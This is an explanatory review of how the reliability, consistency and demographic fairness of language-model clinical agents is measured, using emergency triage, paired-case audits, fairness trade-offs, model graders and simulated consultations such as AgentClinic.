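# Reliability of large language models as clinical agents across care settings and patient groups

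## Clinical agents and the question of their reliability

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. If it receives a written question about a patient, it returns a written answer. A clinical agent is a language model that works through a clinical task in several steps: questioning the patient, searching the health record, ordering tests, reading the results, and deciding on a diagnosis or a level of urgency.

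Some patients now reach a clinical agent before they reach staff. Hughes (2026) reported on December 3, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the North Carolina institute is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload, not whether callers who urgently needed a nurse still got one, or whether an eighty-year-old or someone with halting English was as likely to get one as other callers. Those are questions about reliability, which is how dependably an agent gives a correct decision over repeated runs and many cases. A closely related property is robustness, which is how well performance holds up when an irrelevant detail changes or the agent moves to a different care setting.

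### What makes a language model an agent

Most earlier medical software gave a single answer to each input. A chest X-ray model, for example, takes an image and returns a prediction. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 200 studies, distinguishes agents from such software because they reason over several steps, keep track of what happened earlier and use outside tools.

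A clinical agent differs from a bare language model in a few ways. It holds a dialogue, so it has to choose its questions. It can read the health record and use tools, such as a guideline search, a dosing calculator or a way to order a blood test. At some point it also has to stop and commit to a decision, because an emergency department can't do much with an answer that leaves several possibilities open.

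The stakes of that decision depend on what the agent is allowed to do with it. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) distinguish between recommending an action and executing it. In their account, current systems mostly gather and prepare information, and a clinician makes the final decision. They also argue that agents often fail through errors in the workflow, such as stopping too early, using the wrong tool or not reporting uncertainty, rather than through a single bad prediction.

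Few clinical agent designs include a way to detect declining performance. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 agent studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76% fully implemented a link to outside medical knowledge, but about 98% had no mechanism for detecting drift, the gradual change in patients or data that can make a system less accurate after it goes into use.

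### One patient, step by step

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman walks into a US emergency department in the evening. Her chest has felt heavy since the afternoon, she is slightly nauseated, and she blames lunch. The first decision is her triage level, the urgency rating that determines whether she goes straight to a room or waits.

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. The nurse works down from the top:

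| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | No pulse |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Possible ectopic pregnancy |
| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more kinds of resource | Blood tests and an X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, will probably need one kind | Stitches for a cut |
| 5 | Stable, will probably need none | A prescription refill |

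A final check of vital signs can still raise a patient's priority. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider that priority.

The woman belongs in level 2 because the handbook lists active chest pain that might come from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart as an example of a high-risk situation. But an agent can make mistakes well before it assigns a level. It may accept lunch as the explanation and never ask whether the heaviness spreads to her arm or jaw. It may ask, hear "sort of, it comes and goes," and record that as a no. It may mistake last year's normal heart tracing in the health record for today's. It may order a new tracing, read it correctly, and stop without ordering the blood test that would have shown heart damage.

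The agent may also make its first mistake at the last step. It lists a heart attack as a possible diagnosis but skips the question about high risk and starts counting resources. The patient will need blood tests and a heart tracing, which count as two kinds of resources, so the agent assigns her level 3. Her heart rate is 96, so the check on vital signs doesn't catch the mistake, and she goes to the waiting room. This is under-triage, which means assigning a less urgent level than the case calls for.

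Early errors are especially difficult because every later step builds on them. If the agent never asked about the patient's arm, its conclusion may still follow from the information it had, and someone who sees only "level 3" can't tell which step failed.

Triage is hard for nurses too, so the human baseline is far from perfect. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct triage level 59% of the time, and research in which their accuracy on the high-risk question was about 43%.

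### From exam questions to agents

Early evaluation skipped nearly all of these steps. In 2023 the standard evidence was the licensing exam. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (Mehandru, Miao and colleagues, 2024) opens its argument by citing scores of 85% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the US licensing exam. Both scores were high, though now dated, but they don't measure whether a model can take a history, because in an exam question somebody has already taken it. The woman with the heavy chest would be described in a paragraph that included the relevant facts and left out her lunch. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence is "supplied to the model," and that gathering it through dialogue is both less studied and more demanding.

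Mehandru and colleagues proposed adapting a practical exam that medical schools increasingly use to address the same problem with students. In it, the student takes a history, examines a patient and deals with surprises. In the version for models, an "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examination", evaluators would put the agent in a simulated clinic, much as engineers put self-driving software in simulated traffic, and score the steps along the way as well as the final answer. The proposal also called for panels of human judges, outside datasets, monitoring after deployment, and randomized trials to find out how well the simulations match real care. Simulations followed quickly, but the other measures have been slower, and Xu and colleagues still found research in 2026 concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings.

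### Vignettes, hospital records and simulated patients

The simplest test case is a vignette, a short written description of a patient. Vignettes are cheap to produce, they stay the same from one test to the next, and a researcher can change a single word while leaving the rest alone. Like exam questions, they also supply the evidence, so the model does not have to gather it.

For cases closer to practice, researchers use hospital records, very often the same ones. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) contains de-identified records of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2008 and 2022. The data were deliberately left uncleaned, so they still contain the gaps and errors of daily practice. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), the emergency department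 part, covers about 425,000 stays from 2011 to 2019 and includes each patient's complaint, vital signs, race, gender and triage level. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (Shen and Guo, 2025) turns MIMIC-IV records into 9,629 structured triage cases.

The database is popular partly because researchers have lacked alternatives. When *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)* introduced a newer collection, MIMIC-IV-ED was still the only public emergency dataset. One drawback of this dependence is that tests built on the original cohort include no children, because it excluded anyone under 18 at their first visit (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

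The "correct" triage level in these records is also the one a nurse in Boston assigned under local rules. MIMIC's *The triage table* lists stroke among the conditions that trigger level 1. The national handbook reserves level 1 for patients who need a lifesaving intervention, and it counts a brain scan for stroke as a diagnostic test rather than a lifesaving intervention. An agent that followed the handbook exactly could therefore be marked down on a stable stroke patient.

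Tests of dialogue use a patient simulator, a language model that plays the patient from a case file, because records can't answer questions. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), the simulator is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. At every turn it receives the full medical record, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message, and writes the reply. It does not see the agent's reasoning or the scoring sheet, which keeps it from accidentally confirming the agent's guess. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) also hide the diagnosis from the model that writes the replies, since real patients don't know theirs.

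Patient simulators can produce convincing individual replies, but whole conversations are harder to get right. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, asked people to tell the replies of simulated patents from those of real ones, and their accuracy on the simulated replies was below chance. Physicians who audited 32 simulated dialogues for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) judged 93.8% of the patient's turns realistic. However, physicians reading full dialogues for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that some simulated patients volunteered their own differential diagnosis, which greatly helps the agent and which real patients can't be relied on to do.

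An agent's score in a simulated consultation depends partly on how the patient was built, as an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues with human interviewers suggests. Two psychology experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients, with two versions of each of 30 cases. In one version, a model received the raw case file and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, the file was first turned into a structured profile, with rules about what the patient would volunteer and what they would reveal only if asked directly. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 24 of the 30 raw versions and 29 of the 30 structured ones. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the cases and the experts were the same, so the simulator is the most likely source of the difference.

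### Four things that can vary

An agent that is right in 90% of cases could still be unreliable in four ways that the average doesn't show. Its decisions could vary from run to run, or with the wording, the care setting or the patient's group.

The same case can end differently from one run to the next because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. In a dialogue the differences build up, since a different opening question brings a different answer. An average accuracy of 90% could mean that the model gets every case right nine times in ten, or that it always gets nine cases in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps a lot in the first situation but not at all in the second. This is why *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a study of liver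 cancer diagnosis, counts errors in single runs and, separately, the cases that most of five independent runs got wrong.

Wording covers how the patient, or whoever wrote the case, phrases things. In an example from Mansouri and colleagues, the model correctly diagnosed a heart attack in a simulated 45-year-old woman in 6 turns when she spoke clearly. When she was vague about dates and knew few medical terms, the model took 14 turns and got the diagnosis wrong. Across seven open-weight models, realistic communication problems lowered accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points. Sensitivity to phrasing explains only part of this drop, because a forgetful patient also gives less information, and a human doctor would presumably lose some accuracy too.

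The care setting includes the specialty, the hospital, the language and the available equipment. In the liver cancer study, a checking model selected the half of the cases that looked safest to accept without human review. Of the accepted diagnoses, 98.9% were correct when the input included all the evidence from before surgery, and 84.6% were correct when imaging was removed. The higher figure therefore would not apply to a clinic without a scanner.

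Comparisons between settings need the same measure in each, but often don't have it. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each triage category (these are not agents). The best ones triaged 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly, and on real-world cases they agreed with an existing algorithm 56.1% of the time. The 16-point gap may not reflect a drop in accuracy, because the algorithm may itself be wrong.

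Average accuracy is most misleading about patient groups, because groups differ in size. For example, an agent that is right for 50 of 100 minority patients and 850 of the other 900 is 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for the minority.

More refined summary measures have the same problem. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the bad outcome above one who doesn't. They warn that such a figure does not establish better performance at the threshold used to decide whether a patient gets a bed or a chair, and they ask for separate checks on subgroups.

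### Equal accuracy and equal care for the same case

Whether an agent is equally accurate for all patient groups is easily confused with whether it gives the same care to the same case. An agent that recognizes 90% of heart attacks in men and 80% in women is not equally accurate. A paired case tests for the same care by using two versions of one case that differ in a single detail. An agent fails this test if it assigns level 2 to "a 58-year-old man with chest heaviness" and level 3 to "a 58-year-old woman with chest heaviness" when every other word is the same.

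An agent can pass either test and fail the other. Imagine one that ignores the patient's sex altogether. Its decisions never differ within a pair. Yet if it handles nausea and back pain badly as signs of a heart attack, and more of the women in the hospital's records have those signs, it will be less accurate for women. Now imagine 100 paired cases in which the agent under-triages the woman in ten pairs and the man in ten others. Its accuracy is 90% for each sex, which looks perfectly even, and in 20 of the 100 pairs the patient's sex went along with a different level of care. (Some of those 20 might have differed anyway on a simple rerun, a complication that any count of this sort has to deal with.)

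Checking whether an agent is equally accurate across patient groups requires a correct answer to compare with. In triage that answer usually comes from a nurse, so an agent that reproduced disparities in nurses' decisions would score as accurate for every group. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found Black patients in the US veterans' health system received less urgent levels than white patients, and other research that found older people were under-triaged. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), an analysis of one US center's records from 2011 to 2019, found that men were more likely than women to get an urgent level, after adjustment for vital signs, diagnoses and other factors.

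We can test whether an agent gives equal care without knowing the correct answer, by comparing its responses to two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that should not matter. The patient's sex is often such a detail, but not always. If a 25-year-old with sudden lower abdominal pain is a woman rather than a man, an ectopic pregnancy is possible, which is a reason to assign level 2. An agent that assigned the same level to both versions could be making a dangerous mistake.

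## How consistency is measured

Two studies that both report "bias" in a medical language model may have measured different things. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, and 22 of them found bias. But the methods varied so much, from accuracy scores to analyses of word choice, that the reviewers could describe the results but not pool them into one estimate. Most of the measures in use are simple fractions, and the difficulty is that each leaves something out.

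### Right once and right every time

Average accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure repeatability as well. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks.

If an agent has probability p of getting a case right in one run, its chance of getting it right k times in a row is p^k. The average of this chance across cases is called pass^k. For example, a hypothetical agent with 90% average accuracy has a pass^5 of 59% (0.9^5) if it has a 90% chance of getting each case right, but 90% if it always gets the same nine cases in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong.

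Comparing how often an agent succeeds in a single run with how often it succeeds in every repeated run shows whether its failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now long outdated, completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight of eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

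In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. They calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Suppose an agent is right in 9 of 10 runs (again an invented example). There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, and 126 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 50%. Raising the observed 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%, but this method's estimates are too high on average when runs are few. The p^k shortcut also assumes independent runs, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs are often linked. If the record search is down all afternoon, every run that afternoon may fail.

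The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the agent that gets every case right nine times in ten, pass@5 is 99.999%. This measure is sensible for writing software, where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works, but poor for triage, where nobody knows which of the five answers is right.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. Its outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score for a task is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A hypothetical agent that is right nine times in ten on every case scores 0.64, while one that always fails the same tenth of its cases and always succeeds on the rest scores 1. A high score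 therefore does not show whether the agent's answers are correct.

All of these measures need repeated runs, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that studies too often report a success rate from a single run. When several runs all succeed, the usual formula puts the uncertainty at zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true success rate may still be below 100%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, for example, has a 59% chance of succeeding in five runs out of five.

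To measure consistency under rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. But if rewording 100 hypothetical cases makes an agent get ten wrong that it used to get right, and ten right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy is unchanged and the ratio is 1, although 20 patients now get a different answer. To find those 20, a researcher has to compare the answers case by case.

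### Flips and their direction

Paired cases allow decisions to be compared between two groups. The flip rate is the number of pairs in which the decision differs, divided by the total number of pairs. The directional ratio is the number of flips that go against one group divided by the number that go against the other. The average gap is the difference between the two groups' overall rates, which equals the difference between those two counts, divided by the total number of pairs.

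The table gives three invented results for 1,000 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex. In each case, the model decides whether the patient gets a room at once or waits. A flip "against women" is a pair in which only the woman waits.

| Flips against women | Flips against men | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 12% | 2:1 | 4 points |
| 60 | 60 | 12% | 1:1 | 0 |
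| 8 | 4 | 1.2% | 2:1 | 0.4 points |

If 60 decisions flip in each direction, the average gap is zero, even though 12% of patients get a different decision in the two versions. The ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other doesn't show how many there are. It is 2:1 both for the agent with 120 flips and for the agent with 12, although the first affects ten times as many patients.

Measured consistency also depends on how a change is defined. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, counts a flip whenever the assigned level changes on the five-level scale, but bases its average gap on levels 1 and 2 against the rest. A move from level 3 to level 4 therefore raises the flip rate but doesn't change the average gap.

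### The rerun floor

Some flips would have happened on a rerun with nothing changed. The flip rate between identical runs is called the rerun floor. If an agent chooses "room now" with probability p, two runs disagree when exactly one of them produces that choice, so the floor is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the floor is 18%.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency by running 16 synthetic vignettes ten times each through an agent that made six yes-or-no decisions per patient. On average, two runs of the same vignette disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Most of the disagreement came from a few contested cases, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision. Across six models,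 the overall disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's maker nor its disclosed size predicted it.

How to read the 60–60 split depends on those figures. If the floor is also 12%, an agent that ignores sex would produce this split. If the floor is 1%, the patient's sex must cause most of the flips, with some cases going against women and about as many against men.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that subtracting the floor (the flip rate between repeated runs of the same version) from the flip rate between two versions does not correctly measure bias. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate is the average of the two versions' floors plus the square of the difference in probability. Suppose a hypothetical agent gives a room to the man in one version with probability 0.9 and to the woman in the other with probability 0.8. This is a serious difference, but it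 adds only 0.01 to the expected flip rate.

- Only the woman waits with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and only the man waits with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the expected flip rate is 26%.
- The floor is 18% for the man's version and 32% for the woman's, which averages 25%.

A difference of ten percentage points has raised the flip rate by only one point. An auditor who reran only the woman's version would find a flip rate below the floor and might declare the agent fair. The direction of the flips is a much clearer signal, with 18 going against the woman for every 8 against the man. A flip rate within the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, and a lopsided split needs a separate check, such as an exact paired test of whether chance alone would produce it. Such a test can still miss effects that run in opposite directions in different cases, which can be found only by running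 both versions repeatedly.

The pilot run by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise passes for a finding. Relabeling the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks alarming until one sees that the supposedly identical rerun changed 5 of 24. (A reworded prompt had slipped into the reference run, so even those five were not pure noise.)

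Reducing a model's randomness only partly helps. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, three of four models run on the researchers' own computer stopped disagreeing with themselves, but a model they reached over the internet did not. A test at temperature 0 also measures a different agent from one that runs with randomness in the clinic. If relabeling the patient moves the chance of being given a room from 51% to 49%, the change is minor in normal use but may flip the decision every time at temperature 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, separately for each decision, how often a model disagrees with itself, using both the original and relabeled patient and the settings the hospital will use.

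Some audits now do part of this. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) checked stability first and dropped one model, MedGemma-4B-PT, whose predictions agreed exactly across reruns only 3.72% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reported its estimates with the floor and the smallest effect it could have detected.

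### Changing the label and changing the person

Researchers often trace paired cases back to counterfactual fairness, an idea from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. By their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the group, a for the person's actual group, a′ for another one, and X for everything else on record. The definition then requires, for every possible decision y:

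P(decision would be y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(decision would be y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation describe the same real person, and only the imagined group differs. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a diagram with equations that specify what influences what. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background factors from the record, sets the group to its other value, and then recalculates everything that the group influences.

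A paired case leaves out that last step. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color overcharges members of that race, but swapping the race in its files would produce a flip rate of zero because race isn't in the formula. Counterfactual fairness detects the problem because it considers that the car might not be red if the driver's race were different.

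A vignette might describe a woman whose earlier doctors attributed her chest pain to anxiety. If a researcher changes only "woman" to "man", the history still mentions anxiety, although a man with the same pain might have been given an electrocardiogram instead. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore describe their method as a test of whether the agent responds to the wording of the label. A model may ignore an explicit label and still react to a name or a ZIP code. The pain audit tests for one such cue by signaling identity only through names. It uses two names per group so that an effect specific to one name isn't mistaken for an effect of race.

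The full definition also has problems in medicine. Its causal model rests on strong assumptions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) singles out the assumption that the individual's other features stay the same when the category changes. Taken strictly, the definition also generally rules out using anything that group membership has caused. If poverty has made a patient's asthma worse, a fair agent would have to disregard how bad the asthma is, which no triage nurse would accept. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit only some causal paths, but someone then has to decide which paths are acceptable. The paired case is a cruder test, but anyone can run it without settling those questions.

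### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Comparisons between groups of different patients raise another difficulty. Equal accuracy means that the agent makes the same share of correct decisions in each group. It counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary bed as the same kind of error, so researchers usually look at the errors separately, with these quantities:

- **Prevalence (p):** the share of the group that is ill.
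- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of ill patients whom the agent fails to flag.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of healthy patients whom it flags.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged patients who really are ill.

Error rates are equal when both the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR) match across groups. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) also seems a reasonable requirement, since it makes an alarm equally likely to be correct whoever the patient is. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect predictor generally can't meet all three requirements when the condition is more common in one group.

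The derivation takes three steps. In a group of N patients, pN are ill, and the agent correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the number of healthy patients, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

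If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups and p is not, the FPR has to differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 patients with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill and missed | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

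A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B, and accuracy differs by 12 percentage points, although the agent's design does not single out either group. Raising the false positive rate (FPR) in group B to 0.20 would produce 160 false alarms alongside the 160 correct ones, and group B's positive predictive value (PPV) would drop to 0.5. Only special cases avoid this trade-off, most notably a perfect predictor, which has no false alarms in any group.

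Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and at those rates, high-risk ratings that are equally accurate for both groups produce unequal error rates.

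Calibration is a closely related requirement on predicted risks. A score is calibrated across groups if, among patients given a 30% risk, the same share turns out to be ill in each group, and that share should be about 30%. For agents that assign triage levels instead of percentages, Young and Matthews compare how often men and women at the same level went on to be admitted to the hospital. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word for something else, whether an agent that says it is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time.)

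A calibrated score can still have different PPVs in different groups, because PPV depends on how far the flagged patients' risks lie above the cutoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a score that is calibrated by construction and two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. With a shared cutoff of 0.5, the PPVs are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the score misses 28.2% of the cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.3 makes the error rates nearly equal. But a patient with a 40% risk is then flagged in the second group and not in the first, and by Chouldechova's relation the second group's PPV falls to about 54%.

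The measure to prioritize depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single cutoff. Triage resembles the screening test, since a nurse can correct a false alarm within minutes, while a patient whose heart attack is missed may wait for hours.

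The false positive rate is the hardest of these numbers to interpret. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that a difference between groups can reflect poor calibration, different prevalence, or both. The rate also depends on who seeks care. If 500 more people from group A came in with trivial complaints and the agent correctly flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would halve from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the agent treated everyone the same way as before. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that making predictions worse for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate.

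Paired cases avoid the conflict because every case appears once in each group, so the prevalence is the same by design. Pairing also hides any difference in the illnesses that bring each group to a hospital.

### Groups too small to show a difference

Suppose a hospital test includes ten minority patients with heart attacks, and the agent misses two of them (20%), compared with 10% of heart attacks among other patients. The observed miss rate is twice as high for minority patients, but an agent with a true miss rate of 10% would miss two or more out of ten about 26% of the time. An agent with a true miss rate of 20% would also catch all ten about 11% of the time and appear flawless.

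Subgroups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Dividing 1,000 patients by sex, three age bands and five racial groups leaves an average of 33 in each cell, most of them without the condition in question. With paired cases, the number of flips (pairs in which the model's answer changes) limits what a study can detect. If a subgroup has only four flips and all of them go against women, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. "No significant difference" in a small subgroup therefore means very little unless the study also reports how large a difference it could have detected.

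### Graders that are language models

A page of advice is harder to compare with a reference than a triage level is, and grading by physicians is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model grade it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 healthcare studies that do this and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a great deal between tasks. These graders may favor the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of related models.

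Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, all since superseded, with physicians as graders on five clinical tasks. On real emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases with a 19-point scoring sheet, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and the other two 30% or less. The three models' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 points. None systematically favored its own answers on the four tasks checked for this. Training a smaller model on 93 answers scored by physicians raised its agreement with them on the difficult cases from 46% to 61%.

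Model graders seem to do better on narrow questions than on judgments about caution. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained human annotators gave the same verdict on 95.37% of 3,864 specific checklist items, though all the graded answers came from a single model. On caution, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four models grade 50 answers to questions that lacked important information, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Adding model graders would not have solved this, because graders with the same bias will agree with one another and still be wrong.

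For paired cases, a uniformly harsh grader does little harm because it marks down both versions, but one that scores the same answer differently on different days creates flips that the agent never made. If the grader can see the patient's race or sex, any bias it has gets mixed up with the agent's, so it makes sense to hide those details where the answer allows.

An automated grader can also miss the problems an audit is meant to find. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, all at the company John Snow Labs, used GPT-5 to score eleven models and had people review about a tenth of the answers. The reviewers found that the grader sometimes missed recommendations that changed with the patient's demographics for no clinical reason. It also gave too much credit to warm, sympathetic answers that left out an urgent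 safety step.

Many audits have no clinician review. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and sex to 150 exam questions and found that six models changed their answer in 20.3% of comparisons. Counting these changes needs no grader because the questions are multiple choice. Some of the changes may be reasonable, however, because the added line could also describe a newborn as 45 years old. Their count of 3,128 signs of stereotyping in the explanations is weaker evidence, because it was made entirely by GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, and no clinician checked it.

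## Simulated consultations

Simulated consultations let researchers observe how an agent takes a history without putting patients at risk. They can also run the same case repeatedly, changing only one factor, such as the number of questions or the patient's temperament. But a low score can be partly due to flaws in the simulated patient.

### Inside AgentClinic

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic in which language models play all four parts. The doctor is the model under test. It starts with little more than an instruction, such as to evaluate a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. The patient is given the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis. The measurement agent has the examination findings and test results, and reports them only when the doctor orders a test. The moderator has the correct diagnosis and takes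 no part in the conversation.

In each exchange, the doctor asks the patient a question or orders a test, and the patient or the measurement agent replies. The doctor normally gets 20 exchanges, so each test leaves one fewer question for the patient. After the last exchange, the doctor must name a diagnosis. The moderator answers only yes or no, depending on whether it is the same disease as the correct diagnosis.

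The main set has 215 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. GPT-4 divided each question into the information each role may see, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The model now has to ask for the facts included in the original question.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current agents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the exam-derived cases, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4 and 4.5% for Meta's Llama 2. On cases built from MIMIC-IV hospital records, accuracy was lower, at 42.9% for Claude and 34.0% for GPT-4. Models' scores on the original multiple-choice questions only weakly predicted their scores in the simulated clinic.

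Three physicians worked under the same rules and averaged 54%, with a reported uncertainty of 28.5 points either way. That range includes the scores of eight of the eleven models, so the comparison is no basis for ranking any of those eight above or below doctors.

Part of the trouble was that the models didn't find out enough. In a sample of cases, the researchers counted how many of the relevant facts GPT-4 had obtained by the end, and the average was 67%. It was 72% in the cases that GPT-4 got right and 63% in those it got wrong. The difference goes in the expected direction, but nine points isn't much, and missing facts probably explain only some of the errors. (The count also treats all facts alike, although one missing blood test can matter more than five missing details of family history.)

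The limit on exchanges had a much larger effect on GPT-4:

| Exchanges allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

With only 10 exchanges, GPT-4 sometimes used them all without offering a diagnosis, so its 25% score reflects missing diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that scores decline after 20 exchanges because the conversation gets longer, and older models handled long conversations poorly. An arbitrary limit on exchanges cut GPT-4's score in half, so its 52% means little unless the limit is also reported.

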